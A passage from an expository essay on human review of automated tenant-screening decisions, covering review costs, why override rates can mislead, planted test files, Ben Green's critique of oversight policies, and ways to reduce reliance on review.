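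If Torres had not replied, or her lease had conflicted with the docket, the reviewer would have referred the file upward to a second reviewer, who would have received the documents without the first reviewer's provisional answer and would not have treated her silence as an admission. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, recommends that more than one person independently review high-stakes decisions, with a documented way to settle disagreements. The advice is sensible, but Skitka's experiment with pairs found no clear benefit from a second reviewer.

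### What the review costs

Twenty minutes is a reasonable guess for a file like this one, if the court's records are online.

| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the application and write a provisional answer | 3 |
| Check whether the record is the applicant's | 4 |
| Find the docket and read the outcome | 5 |
| Apply the written criterion | 1 |
| Write to the applicant and read the reply | 3 |
| Compare the answer with the recommendation and decide | 1 |
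| Record the reasons and attach the documents | 3 |

Suppose a regional office handles 400 applications a month for several apartment complexes, and the software flags 20 percent of them.

400 × 0.20 = 80 flagged applications

80 × 20 minutes = 1,600 minutes, or about 27 hours

Some extra work makes the review more reliable. A second person might spend 20 minutes on each of eight doubtful files. The reviewer might also spend ten minutes on each of 20 files that the software recommended accepting, so she can't assume that every file she sees is a likely denial. Five test files would take another 100 minutes. The total is about 34 hours a month, a fifth of a full-time job. At an assumed $35 an hour including benefits, that is about $1,200, or $3 per application, compared with a typical application fee of $40 to $59.

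These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the software flagged 40 percent of applicants and each file took 40 minutes, the basic review alone would take 107 hours. Review time also varies widely around the average. Confirming that an income is below the limit may take two minutes, while checking a case in a distant county with paper records may take days.

If we assume that one in ten recommended denials is wrong, and the reviewer catches four out of five of those, the office corrects about six wrong denials a month. Each correction costs roughly $190, or about three days' rent on Torres's apartment. The landlord pays for the review but the applicant gets most of the benefit, so many landlords may not buy it unless a law or a lawsuit gives them a reason to.

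### Why an override rate cannot measure quality

The office can most easily count how often its reviewers depart from the software's recommendation. The Dutch authority calls this count a starting point for further investigation, and it can't be more than that. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 denials, of which 100 are wrong, and two reviewers each see all 1,000.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | No review |
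|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong denials corrected | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Correct denials overturned | 5 | 45 | 0 |
| Mistakes left at the end | 60 | 140 | 100 |

Both reviewers override 5 percent of the files. Reviewer A removes two-fifths of the mistakes, while Reviewer B leaves more mistakes than there would have been without review. Reviewer B does exactly as well as someone who overrides 50 files at random, because a random 5 percent of the files would on average include 5 percent of the wrong denials.

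Signal detection theory separates ability from willingness to object. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to AI models that check recommendations, but the mathematics is the same for people. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a reviewer tells wrong recommendations from correct ones:

d′ = z(share of wrong recommendations rejected) − z(share of correct recommendations rejected)

The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Reviewer A rejects 45 percent of the wrong recommendations and 0.6 percent of the correct ones, for a d′ of about 2.4. Reviewer B rejects 5 percent of each, for a d′ of zero. The criterion measures how much evidence of a problem a reviewer needs before rejecting a recommendation. A manager who tells staff to override more often may lower the criterion without making anyone better at spotting errors.

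Checking the overrides would quickly show that only five of Reviewer B's 50 were right. But it would not show what a reviewer had missed. A reviewer who overrode only the five most obvious mistakes would have a perfect record while leaving 95 wrong denials in place.

The office could also recheck a sample of the decisions that reviewers left unchanged. The EDPS gives 10 percent as an example sampling rate. Each reviewer here left 950 denials unchanged, so a sample of 95 would contain on average five or six mistakes for Reviewer A and nine or ten for Reviewer B. Chance could easily hide that difference. Rechecking is therefore a slow way to measure a reviewer's performance, but it is still worthwhile because the office can find applicants whose denials it should reverse.

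### Test cases with known errors

Mixing test cases that contain a known error into ordinary work directly measures what a reviewer misses. The Dutch authority and the ICO both suggest versions of this, which they call "mystery shopping". The EDPS recommends recording how accurately and quickly staff respond.

Suppose a reviewer catches 24 of 30 planted errors, or 80 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval, using the exact binomial method, runs from roughly 61 to 92 percent, so a reviewer whose true catch rate was 65 percent could score this well by luck. If a colleague caught 20 of 30, the office would have little reason to think her worse. If the reviewer caught 96 of 120, the interval would narrow to about 72 to 87 percent, but at five tests a month, 120 tests would take two years. A provider with several reviewers can get a useful figure for the whole team much sooner than for each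 person.

The errors should also vary, although this leaves fewer files for measuring how often the reviewer catches each kind. If ten of the 30 test files involve another person's record and the reviewer catches eight, the confidence interval for the catch rate on that kind of error runs from 44 to 97 percent. The errors should also be realistically hard to find. A planted dismissal that anyone could find on the first page of the docket would produce a score that overstates the reviewer's performance on real files.

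The office needs at least as many test files with correct recommendations as with wrong ones, because even a small rate of false alarms can undo the benefit of review. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. If a leasing reviewer caught 80 percent of wrong denials but also overturned 10 percent of correct ones, then among the 1,000 recommendations above she would correct 80 mistakes and make 90 new ones. To correct more mistakes than she made, she would have to overturn fewer than about 9 percent of the correct denials. The two kinds of mistake are not equally serious, and a provider might accept some extra risk to avoid turning away qualified people, but it should do so knowingly. Requiring a document for every override should keep false alarms low, though nobody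 has measured this in leasing.

The test should count both whether the reviewer noticed a problem and what they finally decided. The experts in *EduPanel* revised 21 percent of their own ratings when the AI system's rating contained a planted error and 17 percent when it was correct. They often recognized a bad rating without changing their own. A leasing reviewer who writes "record may not be hers" and then declines the applicant anyway has failed the test.

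Staff may become less willing to disagree if they think the tests are meant to catch them out. The Dutch authority describes Polish employment offices where staff received a handbook explaining that the system recorded every change, and rarely corrected the software because they feared punishment. A leasing office should therefore tell staff that it uses test files, share the answers soon afterward, and look first for causes such as a confusing screen or too many files. The EDPS similarly recommends looking for the root cause of a failure instead of a scapegoat.

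### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Even a well-tested review can make a bad screening product look acceptable. Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, makes this argument about government software. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that called for human oversight. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasized human discretion and seven required oversight to be "meaningful". He notes that much of his analysis also applies outside government.

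His first objection is that most evidence suggests people can't do what these policies ask. They follow wrong advice, reject good advice, and often override recommendations in harmful ways. American judges, for instance, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations don't reliably help, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

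His second objection is that oversight policies protect the people who chose the software. A vendor can advertise its product as better than human judgment, then blame the human who was supposed to check it when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The Arroyo case is similar, since CoreLogic's instruction to verify the record counted in its favor.

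Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to show that the software was suitable and that people could oversee it effectively, and the public or an elected body would have to approve before anyone used it.

The evidence may be less one-sided than Green suggests. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research as mixed and argues that oversight can work if the person has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. This is a theory of effective oversight and does not prove that leasing offices can provide it. Green himself cites the Allegheny hotline study as evidence that staff corrected many errors, and he considers it promising to have people decide before they see the software's suggestion.

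A better reply in this case is that Torres's reviewer has an easier task than the one Green doubts people can do. Green points out that judging the quality of a prediction can be harder than making one. The reviewer only has to find out whether a court entered a judgment against Torres, not whether Torres will pay her rent. The docket is better evidence of a judgment than the score is.

This reply doesn't meet his second objection. If the office corrects eight bad matches every month and keeps buying reports matched by name alone, its reviewers are helping to keep a faulty product in use. Other landlords who buy the same reports may not check them at all. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that preserve the appearance of human control while weakening it in practice. Real control would include the power to change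 the product. Green recommends improving software that needs many overrides, or dropping it if that fails, and the EDPS agrees that a system needing frequent intervention should not go into use. The provider could decide in advance to demand matching on date of birth or address if more than 5 percent of recommended denials prove wrong. The 5 percent figure is a judgment, but setting a limit beforehand makes the errors harder to explain away later.

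### Changes that reduce the need for review

Narrowing the criteria is the cheapest of these changes. Suppose 30 of the 80 flagged applicants have only an eviction filing without a judgment against them. Setting the software to ignore such filings would save ten hours of review a month and help all 30 without relying on a reviewer's attention. But some court records omit judgments, so the provider would accept a few applicants who had lost their cases. That still seems a better default than treating every missing outcome as a loss, because records so often lack one.

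Removing the score would help in a different way, because a provider with written criteria can apply them directly to the records, and the reviewer has no label to anchor on. So's experiment suggests that more applicants with records would be accepted, though it can't show how many of them would have been good tenants. *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* cites a 2023 National Consumer Law Center report that found no empirical evidence to support using credit reports and scores in tenant screening. If a vendor could show that its score predicted missed rent well, removing it would deprive the reviewer of useful information. Removing the score also wouldn't correct a file that contains someone else's record.

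Sealing eviction records would protect applicants from every landlord at once, including those who would never review a file. But only courts and legislatures can seal records, and data brokers may keep copies made before the sealing order. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights therefore asks lawmakers to make sealing easier and to bar screening companies from reporting sealed cases. It also recommends that landlords be allowed to consider only eviction cases that ended in a judgment on the merits against the tenant. Because landlords with less information might raise rents and deposits, it recommends insurance or guarantee programs for them.

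The organization's June 2026 recommendations to landlords put less weight on human review than its advice to lawmakers does. It wants lawmakers to guarantee renters a timely review by someone who can override the software. For landlords, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights mainly recommends changes that come before a decision:

- Publish a written plan for choosing tenants before anyone pays a fee.
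- Prefer evidence that an applicant can pay now, such as bank transactions, to minimum credit scores, and count gig income.
- Exclude arrests without convictions, and consider only recent, serious offenses.
- Invite applicants to explain a filing, a criminal record or a gap in employment when they apply.
- Require vendors to disclose their data sources, scoring factors and limitations.

Inviting explanations early is the most useful addition to the procedure for Torres. If the application form had asked about eviction filings and requested the court papers, the reviewer might not have needed to write to her. But Torres could not have explained a case she had never heard of, so an early question can't replace showing her the record. The Leadership Conference's *New Report Reveals* (2026) says the recommendations come from a report based on a literature review and interviews with people of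 color who believed that automated decisions had affected them. Such interviews can reveal problems, but they can't show which recommendations would work best.

### Cost, speed and consistency

The industry makes its case for automation mostly in its marketing. That case is still worth answering, because landlords have good reasons to want cheap, quick and uniform decisions.

Cost is the weakest objection for a large provider, since review costs about $3 per application under the assumptions above. The office could also pay a screening company to verify the flagged records. Verifying 80 a month would cost about $560, at the CFPB's figure of around $7 each. This would catch some bad matches and missing outcomes, but the office would still need someone to hear from applicants. An owner of three apartments would spend very little time on review, but she may not know how to read a docket and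 has nobody to refer a doubtful file to.

Speed matters more. Upturn quotes a claim by Checkr, a background check company, that its software sorts criminal charges into categories and reduces the time spent on manual review. That is an advantage if staff spend the saved time on the files that need it. In the example, 300 of the 400 applicants would wait no longer than before, because the reviewer reads only the 80 flagged files and the 20 added ones. A flagged applicant might wait two business days if the reviewer has a question, and holding the apartment for two days would cost about $120 in rent.

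The objection about consistency is the strongest, because two reviewers can read the same docket differently. Upturn replies that uniform treatment doesn't make screening fair if the records reflect discrimination. That is true, but inconsistent reviewers would add a second source of unfairness. The provider can measure consistency by giving every reviewer the same ten test files and comparing their answers. If reviewers disagree about what counts as a judgment, the provider should rewrite the criterion or the glossary. If they agree on the records but disagree on whether an applicant's hardship excuses them, the provider needs clearer grounds for exceptions.
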